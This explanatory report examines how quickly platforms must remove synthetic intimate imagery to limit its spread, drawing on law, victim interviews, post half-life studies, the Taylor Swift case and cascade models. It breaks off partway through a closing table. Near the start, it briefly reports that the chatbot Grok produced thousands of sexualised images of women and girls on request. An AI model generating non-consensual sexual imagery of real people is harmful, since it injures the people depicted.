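# How fast moderation must act to limit the spread of synthetic intimate imagery

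## What is moderation delay, and how is it related to harm?

Synthetic intimate imagery is sexual or nude imagery of a real person that someone has made or altered with software and shared without that person's consent. Moderation delay is the time between when someone posts such an image and when the platform removes it. During that time people view, save and share the image, so the longer the delay, the fewer people removal can keep from seeing it.

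Synthetic intimate imagery came to public notice in December 2017, when Reddit users made dozens of nude pictures of famous women with a face-swapping program. In December 2025, users of X (formerly Twitter) used the chatbot Grok to produce thousands of sexualised images of women and girls. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) traces the tools that came between. The early programs required technical skill, while a present-day "nudifier" app requires only a few minutes and one photograph, such as a yearbook portrait. Newspapers often call such imagery "deepfake pornography", but Ding and colleagues explain that activists object to the phrase because "pornography" suggests that the person took part willingly.

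The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) creates separate offences for publishing authentic and forged intimate images. For an authentic picture of an adult, a prosecutor must show that it came from circumstances in which the person depicted could reasonably expect privacy. A forgery does not record a private moment, so the prosecutor must instead show that the person did not consent to its publication. Both offences also require harm or the intent to cause it. The Act defines a "digital forgery" as a picture that a reasonable viewer could not tell from an authentic one, which excludes crude composites even if they are humiliating. Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* that a woman who took a leaked picture herself may own the copyright and can demand its removal on that ground. Someone whose picture was fabricated by a stranger will rarely have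 that option.

The law treats sexual imagery of children more strictly than sexual imagery of adults. In the United States, possession alone is a federal crime when the imagery shows children, and the FBI has warned that this includes realistic computer-generated images. Whether possessing non-consensual intimate images of adults should be a crime is contested. According to SCL's *Tackling non-consensual intimate image abuse* (2025), a committee of the British House of Commons asked in March 2025 for a possession offence equivalent to the one for child abuse material. The government answered that it would be hard to establish whether the holder lacked consent or a reasonable belief that it had been given. SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, replied that courts already weigh knowledge and belief in child abuse cases.

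Unlike a court, which has time for evidence, a moderator has only the picture. If it shows the sexual abuse of a child, that is enough to act on, because no context makes it acceptable. Qiwei and colleagues observe that nonconsensual intimate images of adults appear among consensual pornography, which X expressly allows. A detector can find nudity but can't determine whether the person consented, and with a good forgery it may not be able to tell whether the body is theirs. Platforms therefore depend heavily on the person depicted to tell them.

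### The life of one image

Creating a synthetic intimate image takes minutes. In Britain the maker may already have committed a crime, because it has been an offence since January 2026 to create such an image without consent or to ask someone else to create it, according to the law firm JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images*. Posting the image is usually a separate act, but Grok put its pictures straight into the comments on X. Other users then reshare the post, and some save the file.

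An automated detector may catch a synthetic intimate image on upload, in which case the delay is close to zero. Otherwise the image stays up until a person objects. A woman may find an image of herself in a casual search or hear about it from friends or strangers. She then has to find the right form, choose a ground for her complaint and wait. The platform checks the image against its own rules and, as Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, against national law. It may then remove the image everywhere or block it only in certain countries.

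An invented case puts hours to these steps.

| Event | Hours after posting | What begins or ends |
|---|---|---|
| First post | 0 | Moderation delay begins |
| A friend tells the woman depicted | 60 | |
| She sends a report | 72 | Notice-to-removal time begins |
| The platform removes the post | 120 | Both end |

The moderation delay here is 120 hours, the full time people could see the image. The notice-to-removal time is 48 hours and measures only how quickly the platform responded to a complaint. For this reason, Truong and colleagues use the time from posting to removal in their study of illegal content on five large platforms. They note that the platforms' own transparency reports typically give the time from notice to action. Legal deadlines also tend to start late. The 48-hour deadline in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) began to enforce in May 2026,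 runs from the receipt of a valid request.

The time from report to removal can be much shorter than the time from posting to removal. Qiwei and colleagues tested X by posting AI-generated nudes of people who do not exist and reporting half of the images as copyright violations. They waited 17 to 19 days before reporting them, partly to give X a chance to find the images unaided. X removed the reported images within 25 hours of the report, but by then they had been up for more than two weeks.

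Removing a post ends the moderation delay but doesn't always stop the image from circulating. Reshares disappear with the original post, but re-uploads, which are new posts of the same file, stay up. When Qiwei and colleagues posted the same picture on X twice and reported one copy, the other stayed up, even when a single account had posted both. Other copies remain on private phones and on sites that ignore removal requests. The New Law Journal cites an estimate by the Revenge Porn Helpline, a British support service, that about 10% of non-consensual intimate images are never taken down and remain accessible in the UK, often on overseas sites.

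### Exposure, reach and prevalence

Exposure is the number of times people see an image, including repeat views. Platforms call these views or impressions. Reach is the number of different people who see it at least once. The companion guide to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* gives the example of a person who looks at the same post every morning for a week, which adds seven views and one viewer. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) defines prevalence as the share of all views on the platform that go to content that breaks its rules.

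In an imaginary school forum, 20 members view posts a total of 2,000 times in a week. One member opens a forged picture of a classmate every morning, and three others see it once each, on the first day. Exposure (total views of the picture) is 10, reach (the number of people who saw it) is 4, and prevalence (the picture's share of all post views) is 10 in 2,000, or 0.5%. If the forum's owner deletes the picture after the third morning, the daily visitor sees it three times instead of seven. This reduces exposure by 40%, to 6, but reach is still 4. A claim that fast moderation "prevents 40%" therefore needs to specify which measure it refers to.

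Truong and colleagues define prevalence differently, as the average fraction of users' feeds that illegal posts occupy, whether or not anyone scrolls down to them. If the picture is one of 50 posts in each of the 20 members' feeds, prevalence by their definition is 2%, even though 16 of the members never saw it.

Facebook preferred its own version of prevalence to a count of hours online because views are distributed unevenly. A few posts gather a huge audience very quickly, while others, as Facebook (2019) pointed out, can stay up for a long time without anyone seeing them. Prevalence is a sensible measure for a company judging its whole service. It is nearly useless to the person in the picture, since doubling the harmless traffic would halve the prevalence without reducing the number of times her image is viewed. She cares about exposure, reach and who the viewers are.

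### What a count of views misses

Facebook stated the premise behind all these measures, which is that content on the internet causes harm by being seen. Interviews with victims partly support this. For *'It's Torture for the Soul'*, McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues (2020) interviewed 75 people in the UK, Australia and New Zealand between November 2017 and July 2018. Of these, 67 were women, and the researchers recruited many of them through Facebook advertisements. Most described the harm as constant, with every new viewing or posting repeating the abuse. If that is right, more views mean more harm.

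Some views do more harm than others, though, and a log of views counts a colleague the same as a stranger. For *There is nothing fake about the harm*, Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 victims and 10 perpetrators of sexual deepfakes in Australia in June 2024. One victim, whom they call Taylor, found forged pictures of herself on a fake page in her name on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content. One of her managers followed the page. When she told him it was fake, he said he had thought it was a "side hustle". Another victim, Kim, lived in a small town, where people took screenshots and her mother began to receive messages. *All of Me Is Completely Different*, a study of people whose abusers had recorded them as children, describes a more extreme case. A colleague recognised one woman from videos online, and she never went back to that job.

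This matters for delay because the same proportional cut in reach can lower the risk by very different amounts. Suppose that one viewer in a thousand knows the victim, and that acquaintances are no more likely than anyone else to see the picture early. After N different viewers, the chance that at least one acquaintance has seen it is 1 − 0.999^N, which is about 10% after 100 viewers, 63% after 1,000 and 99% after 5,000. A removal that halves reach from 200 to 100 nearly halves the risk, from 18% to 10%, but one that halves reach from 10,000 to 5,000 leaves the risk above 99%.

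The assumption about timing is probably too optimistic as well. Someone who wants to hurt a former partner or a schoolmate has good reason to post where the victim's acquaintances will look. Ashanti, another victim Flynn and colleagues interviewed, found a fake account in her name and saw people who already followed her try to sign up to it. In cases like hers, the most harmful views may be among the first few dozen, so a platform would have to act very early to prevent them. Total exposure is likely to be a better guide to harm when the forged picture is of a celebrity.

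Some of the harm occurs even if nobody views the images. *Technology-facilitated Sexual Violence in South Korea* found that 12 of 54 posts on a South Korean website for victims expressed anxiety, whether or not the writer had come across images of herself online. Participants in the study by McGlynn and colleagues described repeatedly searching pornography sites in case their pictures had returned, and one man checked his phone so often that his work suffered. *The psychological impact on and mental health outcomes for victim-survivors* reviews nine studies of children whose abuse involved technology and finds the same fear in all of them. One professional it quotes explains that the offender, or anyone else, could upload the material again at any time.

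Quick removal cannot end that fear, because the victim cannot find out who kept a copy. Ashanti said she would have liked to know that the image was "completely gone". Still, according to *From digital harm to recovery*, a Dutch protocol for first aid after online sexual abuse, getting the images down quickly is the immediate priority for many victims and their families, even though helpers cannot always promise that everything will disappear.

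Getting the images taken down is itself a burden on the victim. Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Law of One's Own*, a study of takedown requests under US copyright law, note that each request removes one instance of an image, so she has to start over when it reappears on the same site or another. If the image is a forgery, she also has to prove that it is fake. Stella, another of the people Flynn and colleagues interviewed, dreaded explaining herself to a male police officer and did not know how she would show that the body was not hers. Even volunteers who only simulated a report, in an experiment described in *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026), grew anxious in front of the blank page on which they had to describe the abuse.

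Many victims never submit a report. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a survey across several countries, found that embarrassment and helplessness keep people from reporting, and that victims make little use of the existing tools or get little help from them. The days a victim spends unable to face reporting add to the moderation delay, but the notice-to-removal times that platforms publish don't include them.

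The interviews offer limited evidence about speed. Very few of the 75 people in the earlier study had suffered from altered images, so what is known about synthetic ones comes mostly from the 15 Australian victims. Both studies relied on people who were willing to talk, and neither compared distress with the number of views or hours online, so they can't show how much suffering a thousand views cause or how much removing an image a day sooner would prevent. However, researchers can count views, and a platform can reduce them by acting sooner. Exposure is therefore the workable measure, as long as one remembers that it doesn't capture suffering directly. Of all the views an image would get if nobody took it down, what share does each hour of delay allow?

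## How soon after posting do most views occur?

On X, an ordinary post receives about half of its first day's views within 80 minutes, a time researchers call the post's half-life. Published half-lives range from under an hour on X to several months on Pinterest, partly because people use the platforms differently and partly because the studies count different things.

The 80-minute figure dates from January 2023, when Twitter had just opened its view counts to researchers. In *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) checked the view counts of about 5,000 tweets 1,000 times over eleven hours, and once more after 24 hours. The median time for a tweet to reach half of its 24-hour views was 79.5 minutes. The mean was higher, 131.6 minutes, because some tweets gained views slowly, and just under 4% had not reached half after eleven hours. In a larger sample of about 22,000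 tweets, views came fastest 72 seconds after posting, on average.

After that peak, the rate of new views fell roughly in inverse proportion to the tweet's age, so a tweet ten times as old gained views a tenth as fast. A total that grows in this way follows a logarithmic curve. The simplest such curve through the measured median is

share of first-day views received after t minutes = ln(1 + 0.2t) / ln(289)

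The curve equals 1 at 1,440 minutes, or 24 hours. At 80 minutes it equals ln(17)/ln(289), which is one half because 17² is 289. Pfeffer and colleagues did not publish this curve, but it agrees with another of their measurements. They found that the median tweet had 3.75 times as many views after 24 hours as after 20 minutes, so it received about 27% of its 24-hour views in the first 20 minutes. The curve gives 28%.

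| Age of the tweet | Share of first-day views already received |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 19% |
| 1 hour | 45% |
| 3 hours | 64% |
| 6 hours | 76% |
| 12 hours | 88% |

The first hour of delay therefore allows 45% of the first day's views, and the twelfth less than 2%. Cutting the delay from two days to one prevents very few views of an ordinary tweet, but cutting it from one hour to ten minutes prevents a quarter of the first day's views.

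The curve covers only the first 24 hours, and many tweets kept gaining views after that. Between the first day and the third, 30% of tweets gained no views, but 34% grew their total by more than a tenth and about 5% by more than half. If a tweet's total grows by half after the first day, it reaches half of that larger total when it has 75% of its first-day views. On the curve above, that takes nearly six hours instead of 80 minutes. The larger sample also left out tweets that disappeared while the researchers were tracking them, which would have included any that Twitter removed for breaking its rules.

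### Half-lives on other platforms

The most widely quoted figures for other platforms come from Scott Graffius, a project-management consultant who updates them on his website. Graffius (2026), in *Lifespan (Half-Life) of Social Media Posts*, gives averages for more than 5.6 million posts from 2025, based on engagement (likes, shares and comments), not views. Outsiders would find these averages hard to check because he pooled the posts from many sources, including proprietary commercial datasets. Researchers still cite his figures. Graffius (2023), in *Research by Scott M. Graffius Referenced*, notes that a *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* article on the effectiveness of moderation cites his 2023 edition.

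*Half-life of Youtube News Videos* (Sargsyan, Dutta and Pfeffer, 2025) measured views of more than 48,000 YouTube news videos from 75 countries over their first 24 hours.

| Platform | Half-life | What it counts | Measured against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 52 minutes (mean) | Engagement | Lifetime total | Graffius |
| Twitter, 2023 | 79.5 minutes (median) | Views | First 24 hours | Pfeffer and colleagues |
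| Facebook | 86 minutes (mean) | Engagement | Lifetime total | Graffius |
| Reddit | 2.5 hours (mean) | Engagement | Lifetime total | Graffius |
| YouTube, news only | 6 hours (median) | Views | First 24 hours | Sargsyan and colleagues |
| Instagram | 18.3 hours (mean) | Engagement | Lifetime total | Graffius |
| YouTube | 10.6 days (mean) | Engagement | Lifetime total | Graffius |
| Pinterest | 4 months (mean) | Engagement | Lifetime total | Graffius |

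The two YouTube figures differ by a factor of about 40. Some of the gap arises because news goes stale quickly, but much of it comes from the period over which total views are counted. A half-life based on views in the first 24 hours can never exceed 24 hours. Suppose a picture gets 500 views in its first two hours, 500 more by the end of the first day and another 1,000 over the following month. Its half-life is two hours if only first-day views are counted, but 24 hours if all views are counted.

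People also keep viewing content after they stop sharing it. *Whose Advantage* (2022), a study of YouTube videos on controversial topics, measured half-lives over 120 days. A video's daily views had rarely fallen to zero even near the end of that period, while tweets about it had usually stopped much sooner. The half-life of reshares, which mathematical models of moderation use, may therefore underestimate the half-life of views.

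On X, the figure for engagement is shorter than the figure for views, even though Graffius measures engagement against the lifetime total. People may mostly like or reply to a post while it is new but keep seeing it for longer, or the feed may have changed between 2023 and 2025. The two datasets are not enough to tell which explanation is right. His average half-life for TikTok is "0 minutes", with exceptions for videos that go viral. This figure is harder to use because it can't literally be the time a video takes to reach half of its audience.

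The order of the platforms is still believable. X and Facebook push new posts down the feed within hours, while people come to YouTube and Pinterest to search, which can turn up old posts.

### Why the average post is a poor guide

A half-life averaged over posts gives a post with ten views the same weight as a post with ten million. For example, suppose 999 posts get ten views each, five of them in the first hour, and one post gets 50,000 views, half of them in the first day. The median half-life is one hour, but the post with a half-life of one day gets 83% of all views.

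Real platforms are at least as unequal. In *Shorter Is Different*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) analysed 248 million videos from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app similar to TikTok. The most popular 0.1% received 58.8% of all views in the first week, while the bottom 80% received 1.6%. More than a third of the videos had ten views or fewer. On Bilibili, a Chinese site for longer videos, the top 0.1% received 28.9%. Recommendation probably explains part of the difference, since Kuaishou's algorithm chooses 90% of what its users watch. Chen and colleagues also found that a little-known account was more likely to have a hit on Kuaishou than on Bilibili, so a moderator on Kuaishou can't assume that an image is harmless just because the person who posted it has few followers.

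The most popular posts keep gaining engagement for longer than ordinary ones. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) covers the Facebook pages of American news publishers in the winter of 2020–21 and defines a viral post as one with at least 14,600 likes, comments and shares. Fewer than 1% of posts went viral, but these drew 45% of all engagement. Among ordinary posts that stayed up, 78% had collected four-fifths of their engagement within a day, compared with 55% of viral posts. About a day after posting, the average viral post was still gaining nearly 1,600 engagements an hour, while an ordinary one was gaining seven or eight. Removing a post after a day therefore prevents little further engagement in most cases, but it can still prevent a lot if the post is viral.

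*Shorts vs. Regular Videos on YouTube* (2024) notes that most videos peak within days of release but a few go viral long afterwards. This can happen when a recommendation feed picks up an old post or an account with a large following shares it. Sargsyan and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of more than 100,000 YouTube videos, which found that outside searches and links tended to cause bursts of views. A randomly chosen video in that analysis took 43% of its lifetime to collect half of its views. At that pace, a video that had been up for two years would have collected half of its views after about ten months.

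If someone's name appears beside a forged picture, a new employer or partner who looks her up may find it years after it was posted, when it no longer appears in people's feeds.

### The Taylor Swift images

The forged sexual images of Taylor Swift that spread on X in January 2024 had already been circulating elsewhere. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *X has paused some Taylor Swift searches* (2024) quotes Ben Decker, founder of the threat-intelligence group Memetica, who traced them to a campaign on fringe platforms to make sexual images of famous women. At least one of the images was online by 6 January, and according to Quartz, they began to spread on X on 24 January, 18 days later. That image therefore reached a mass audience more than two weeks after it was first posted, even though the post that made it famous lasted less than a day.

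The Verge's *Trolls have flooded X with graphic Taylor Swift AI fakes* (2024) describes a post by a verified user that stayed up for about 17 hours and drew more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts. The Taipei Times (2024) reports that X removed the post on Thursday 25 January and puts the count at 47 million views. Cohen's Reuters report, *Taylor Swift searches blocked on X after fake explicit images spread*, gives the same figure, citing the New York Times. Two other outlets give lower numbers. NBC News' *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* reports 27 million views in 19 hours, and Thalen's Daily Dot article, *Explicit AI images of Taylor Swift got 22 million views*, reports 22 million views and more than 71,000 bookmarks.

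These numbers can't all be final counts for one post, because a running total can't fall from 45 million after 17 hours to 27 million after 19. Either the outlets looked at different posts or some recorded the view count well before the end. Taken at face value, the reports imply averages of 1.4 to 2.8 million views an hour.

None of the reports gives hourly view counts, so it is impossible to say how much an early removal would have achieved. The Verge reported 45 million views in 17 hours. If the views came at a steady rate, removal after one hour would have left 2.6 million views and avoided 94%. If they followed the curve for an ordinary tweet, nearly 22 million would have come in the first hour, and the same removal would have avoided only about half. So many views in one hour are hard to believe, and the Facebook data suggest that viral posts build up more slowly than ordinary ones.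 The steady rate is probably closer to the truth. If so, X could have removed the post several hours after it went up and still prevented most of the views.

Other accounts had copies of the images by the time the post came down. The Verge, quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*, reported that as users discussed the viral post, others posted the images again, and "Taylor Swift AI" became a trending topic in some regions. Popular Science's *AI-generated Taylor Swift porn deepfakes ran rampant on X* reports that anyone who searched for that phrase would find the pictures. Thalen found copies that had been up for six hours or more and were drawing tens of thousands of views. Roughly a thousand copies with 45,000 views each would match the main post's total, but nobody has published a count of the copies. Some of the images also reached Facebook.

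Over the weekend X blocked searches for Swift's name, and on Sunday 28 January an executive confirmed that the block was deliberate. The Los Angeles Times' *Taylor Swift searches return to X after temporary block* (2024) reports that on Monday afternoon, searches with her name in quotation marks or with extra words after it still brought up the forgeries. X lifted the block that evening. The block could reduce only later views of the copies, because the main post had been gone for at least two days by Sunday.

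### Ordinary victims and private groups

Swift's case is a poor model for most victims, because her fans organised a mass-reporting campaign within hours and few other people would attract the curiosity of tens of millions of strangers. In the larger sample of tweets from 2023, the median tweet had seven views after half an hour, and only about one in 200 had more than 1,000. If a schoolgirl's classmate posts a forged picture of her from an ordinary account, the audience might typically be a few dozen people, who may include half her class, and most of them would see it on the first day.

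None of the half-life studies measured intimate imagery, so applying their results to it means guessing how its audience behaves. Sexual images of a named person may spread faster than ordinary posts because people send them on as gossip. They may also keep drawing views for longer because people search for the person's name.

Much of the sharing leaves no public record. When someone sends a picture to a school group chat, outsiders can't see how many people view it or which other chats members forward it to. If notifications are on, most of the group could see the picture within minutes. That would leave the victim, who may not be in the group, almost no time to report the picture and have it removed.

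A pornography site with a search box is likely to behave more like YouTube than like X. If its half-life were close to YouTube's average of 10.6 days, more than half of the views would come after the first week. A victim who finds her picture there a week after it was posted would still have good reason to report it, although an ordinary post on X would have had nearly all its views by then.

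## How do cascade and epidemic models turn delay into exposure?

Removing a post prevents its later views, the reshares those views would have led to, and the reshares of those reshares. A half-life describes only a single post, so to include reshares, researchers model the whole cascade, which is the post and all the reshares that descend from it. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, used such a model to estimate the effect of removing every harmful post 24 hours after it appears. For a typical Twitter discussion of climate denial, they found that this prevents about 29% of the posts. Under a different assumption about how people's attention to a post fades, the same calculation shows that it prevents almost none.

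### Reshares of reshares

The simplest model of a cascade is a branching process. Each post directly causes a random number of further posts, and each of those does the same. The reproduction number, n*, is the average number of posts that one post directly causes. Suppose that n* is 0.5 for a forged picture. The first post leads to 0.5 reshares on average, those lead to 0.25 more, those to 0.125, and so on. Round k of resharing contains (n*)^k posts on average, so the expected size of the cascade, including the first post, is

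1 + n* + (n*)² + (n*)³ + … = 1/(1 − n*)

Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media*, derive this sum and explain that it holds only when n* is below 1. At higher values, each round is larger than the one before, and the model cascade never ends. Below 1, the expected size is 2 posts when n* is 0.5, 4 when it is 0.75 and 10 when it is 0.9. The same increase in n* adds more posts as n* approaches 1, so raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a post, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds five. Removing a post early lowers n* because the post has less time to cause others.

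Real cascades on Twitter fit a branching process fairly well. In *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter*, Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues (2020) examined 7,736 cascades about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage and 39,547 cascades of tweets containing web links from October 2010. After the early rounds, each retweet led to a roughly constant average number of further retweets, as a branching process requires. That average was 0.46 for the referendum and 0.90 for the links. The 0.90 figure is probably too high for Twitter as a whole, because the sample favoured links that had spread widely.

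The first post caused more retweets than later posts did, partly because the data left out posts that nobody retweeted. If the first post causes r reshares on average, the expected cascade size becomes 1 + r/(1 − n*). For example, if an account with a large following posts a forged picture and gets 200 direct reshares, an n* of 0.46 implies a cascade of about 371 posts, more than half of which are direct reshares of the first post.

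Twitter's data do not show which copy of a tweet a user saw before retweeting it, so researchers have to guess. Gleeson and colleagues used an algorithm that picks one likely source, or parent, for each retweet. *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (2024) describes a method that weighs how recently each possible parent posted against how many followers it had, and can produce many different versions of the same cascade. Estimates of how many reshares a particular post caused are therefore less certain than counts of total reshares.

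An expected size of four is an average, so most cascades can be much smaller. In *Modelling superspreading dynamics and circadian rhythms in online discussion boards*, Meagher and Friel (2025) estimated that 58–62% of posts on Reddit's Irish forum started no discussion, while a small number drew many replies. They also estimated an expected discussion size of about four for posts made between 4 a.m. and noon, and about 2.5 for those made between 3 p.m. and 2 a.m. A forged picture may likewise spread very little for most victims and very widely for a few, and any percentage from these models is an average over both groups.

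### The parallel with epidemics

In epidemiology the basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. It corresponds to n*. The standard epidemic model, called SIR, divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered (R), and has two rules:

- new infections per hour = β × (S/N) × I
- recoveries per hour = γ × I

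Here β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and γ is the rate at which infected people recover. An infection lasts 1/γ hours on average, so one person infects β/γ others when almost everyone is still susceptible. For a forged picture, susceptible people are those who might share it but have not yet. Infected people are those whose posts still attract reshares, and recovered people are those whose posts no longer do.

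Removing a post ends its infectious period early, much as isolating a patient does. In *Understanding and countering the spread of conspiracy theories in social networks*, Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2021) modelled deletion as a second route out of the infected group. If the deletion rate is d, the reproduction number falls from β/γ to β/(γ + d). For example, if posts would otherwise stay infectious for two hours on average, and moderators delete them at the same rate as attention fades, the reproduction number halves.

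Kauk and colleagues fitted the model to 5,611 uses of hashtags linking 5G phone masts to the coronavirus in 2020. They simulated deletion that began two weeks after the theory appeared, six weeks after it appeared, or two weeks before its peak. Deletion was moderately effective, and starting early mattered less for deletion than for fact-checking. However, the delay they varied was the time before the platform began deleting any posts, not the age of each post when it was deleted, so their result can't show whether a platform should remove a picture after an hour or after a day.

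Contact tracing is a closer match for moderation delay, because health workers have to reach each new case before that person infects others. In the simulations in *Successful contact tracing systems for COVID-19 rely on effective quarantine and isolation*, faster tracing lowered the reproduction number. Tracing that took more than five days on average had almost no effect, however many contacts the tracers found.

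The parallel between epidemics and online sharing has limits. A common epidemic model of sharing assumes that every exposure carries the same independent chance μ of infection, so the chance after k exposures is 1 − (1 − μ)^k and keeps rising. *Information is not a Virus, and Other Consequences of Human Cognitive Limits* (Lerman, 2016) reviews evidence that people online behave differently. On Digg, a site where users voted for news stories, further exposures added little to the chance that a user would share a story. Simulated outbreaks in which Digg users either shared a story at the first exposure or never did were about ten times smaller than the epidemic model predicts and close in size to the real ones. Even the most popular story, about the death of Michael Jackson, reached only about 5% of active users.

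Lerman's explanation is limited attention. People mostly notice what is at the top of their feed, and posts sink faster in the feeds of users who follow many accounts. Well-connected users are therefore less likely to pass on any given post, whereas in an epidemic the people with the most contacts are usually at the greatest risk. Gleeson and colleagues likewise found that a model with limited attention fitted their cascades better than one with a constant chance of transmission.

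People also rarely choose to catch or transmit a disease, while the review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) notes that passing on information involves intentional acts by both sender and receiver. Someone who receives a forged nude of a classmate can decide not to forward it, perhaps from decency or fear of prosecution, and a person with a grudge can post it repeatedly. An epidemic model also counts people who view the picture but don't share it as uninfected, even though each of them adds to the exposure of the woman depicted.

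### Posts that trigger others at a fading rate

A branching process gives the number of reshares but not their timing, which matters for delay. The Hawkes process, which Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971, adds the timing. Seismologists use it for earthquakes, each of which makes aftershocks more likely for a while. In the social media version, each post triggers further posts at a rate that fades as the post ages, and the total rate at any moment is the sum of the contributions from all earlier posts. Each post triggers n* posts over its whole life, so the formula for the expected size still holds.

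The reshare rate can fade in several ways, two of which are common in this research. In an exponential fade, the rate falls by the same proportion in each equal period. If half of the direct reshares come in the first ten minutes, half of the remainder come in the next ten, and after an hour only one in 64 remains. In a power-law fade, the rate drops steeply at first and then more slowly. Two posts can therefore have the same half-life of ten minutes, but the one with the exponential fade has almost finished spreading after an hour, while the one with the power-law fade can keep attracting occasional reshares for weeks.

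In SIR models, an infected person's expected influence fades exponentially. *SIR-Hawkes* (Rizoiu, Mishra and colleagues, 2017) proved that new infections in an SIR epidemic arrive, on average, at the same rate as events in a Hawkes process with an exponential fade and a limited population. This is because infected people recover at a constant rate, so the chance that any one of them is still infectious falls by the same proportion every hour. Anyone who models moderation with the basic SIR equations therefore assumes that a post's influence has no long tail.

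On Twitter the evidence favours the power law. In *SEISMIC*, Zhao, Erdogdu and colleagues (2015) measured how long people took to retweet something after it reached their feeds. The rate was roughly flat for five minutes and then fell as a power law with an exponent of 1.242. The share of retweets still to come therefore fell with an exponent of only 0.242, so waiting ten times as long reduced that share by less than half. Mishra, Rizoiu and Xie (2016), in *Feature Driven and Point Process Approaches for Popularity Prediction*, used a power law to predict the final size of cascades. In their tutorial, Rizoiu and colleagues fitted a power law and an exponential to the first ten minutes of a cascade about a New York Times article. The power law predicted a total of 216 tweets and the exponential predicted 1,603, while the true number was 219. This is a single cascade chosen for teaching, but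 they also found that the exponential predicted less well in general.

Other researchers still assume that attention fades exponentially. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025), which tests ways of ordering a moderation queue, uses this assumption to simulate views of 10,000 posts, following an earlier model of views on Facebook. The right choice may depend on the platform and on whether one counts views or reshares.

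### What removal prevents after a given delay

Schneider and Rizoiu combined a Hawkes process with removal at a fixed age. They collected tweets from the second half of 2022 on two political topics: 479,051 posts with the hashtag #climatescam, and 278,899 with #americafirst or #americansfirst. Their model has five quantities:

- n* is the number of further posts that one post directly causes if it stays up.
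- D is the delay, in minutes, between a post's appearance and its removal.
- c is a short waiting time before people react, which Schneider and Rizoiu set at 30 seconds, or 0.5 minutes.
- a is the memory exponent. The larger it is, the faster people forget the post.
- n*_D is the number of further posts that one post directly causes before its removal.

A post of age t triggers others at a rate proportional to (t + c)^−(1 + a). Adding up this rate from age D onwards shows that a fraction (c/(c + D))^a of the direct offspring is still to come at that age. The half-life is the age at which the fraction equals one half:

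half-life = c(2^(1/a) − 1)

Removal at age D cuts off the remaining fraction and leaves

n*_D = n*[1 − (c/(c + D))^a]

The expected size of the cascade then falls from 1/(1 − n*) to 1/(1 − n*_D), and the share prevented is the proportional reduction:

share prevented = (n* − n*_D)/(1 − n*_D)

For #climatescam, the median n* was 0.75 and the median half-life was 7.48 minutes, which implies that a is about 0.25. The fraction of direct offspring still to come after 24 hours (1,440 minutes) is therefore (0.5/1,440.5)^0.25, or about 13.6%. Removal at that point lowers n* from 0.75 to 0.648, which reduces the expected cascade size by 0.102/0.352, or 29%.

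Schneider and Rizoiu published only one figure in the table, the 24-hour result for the power-law fade (29.18%). The other figures, and the later variations on their example in this section, are this report's calculations. The last column uses an exponential fade with the same n* and half-life.

| Every post removed after | Direct offspring before removal (power law) | Expected posts in the cascade (power law) | Share prevented (power law) | Share prevented (exponential) |
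|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.40 | 1.7 | 58% | 54% |
| 1 hour | 0.52 | 2.1 | 47% | 1% |
| 24 hours | 0.65 | 2.8 | 29% | 0% |
| 48 hours | 0.66 | 3.0 | 26% | 0% |
| Never | 0.75 | 4.0 | 0% | 0% |

The exponential and power-law fades predict nearly the same benefit from removal at ten minutes, but very different benefits after an hour. With an exponential fade, removal after the first hour prevents almost no posts. With a power law, removal at 48 hours still prevents more than a quarter of them, only three percentage points less than removal at 24 hours. Whether late removal is worthwhile therefore depends on how slowly attention fades after most of it has gone, which a half-life alone doesn't show.

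The power law probably exaggerates the benefit of very late removal. It gives 20% for removal after a week and 9% after a year. Schneider and Rizoiu's data cover only six months, so the one-year figure is an extrapolation, and few people would expect a year-old tweet to have that much of its influence left.

The 24-hour result is also sensitive to c, which Schneider and Rizoiu fixed instead of estimating. If c is five minutes and n* and the half-life stay the same, the memory exponent rises to about 0.76 and the share of posts prevented by removal after 24 hours drops from 29% to 4%. Removal after 24 hours would prevent only about 0.5% of the posts in the tutorial's New York Times cascade, which had fitted values of about four minutes for c and 1.33 for the exponent. By contrast, the slower fade that Zhao and colleagues measured gives 38% when combined with an n* of 0.75. That figure is probably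 too high, because they measured only how quickly people react to a post in their feed and allowed separately for posts becoming less interesting as they age.

For the nationalist hashtags, the median reproduction number (n*) was 0.44 and the half-life was 13.97 minutes. Schneider and Rizoiu estimate that removing these posts after 24 hours would prevent 13.29% of the harm. To prevent 20%, a platform would have to remove each post within 2.22 hours, while for #climatescam it could take more than a day. The difference in reproduction numbers explains why #climatescam allows more time despite its shorter half-life.

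### Why removal prevents more of what spreads best

Suppose a platform removes every post after 24 hours and posts fade as in the climate example. Each post then causes 13.6% fewer direct offspring, whatever n* is, so the first round of reshares is 13.6% smaller. The second is about 25% smaller, because there are fewer posts to reshare and each has less time to be reshared. The third is 36% smaller and the fifth 52%. Highly contagious content has many more posts in these later rounds than content that barely spreads.

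| n* | Expected posts without removal | Expected posts with removal after 24 hours | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 6% |
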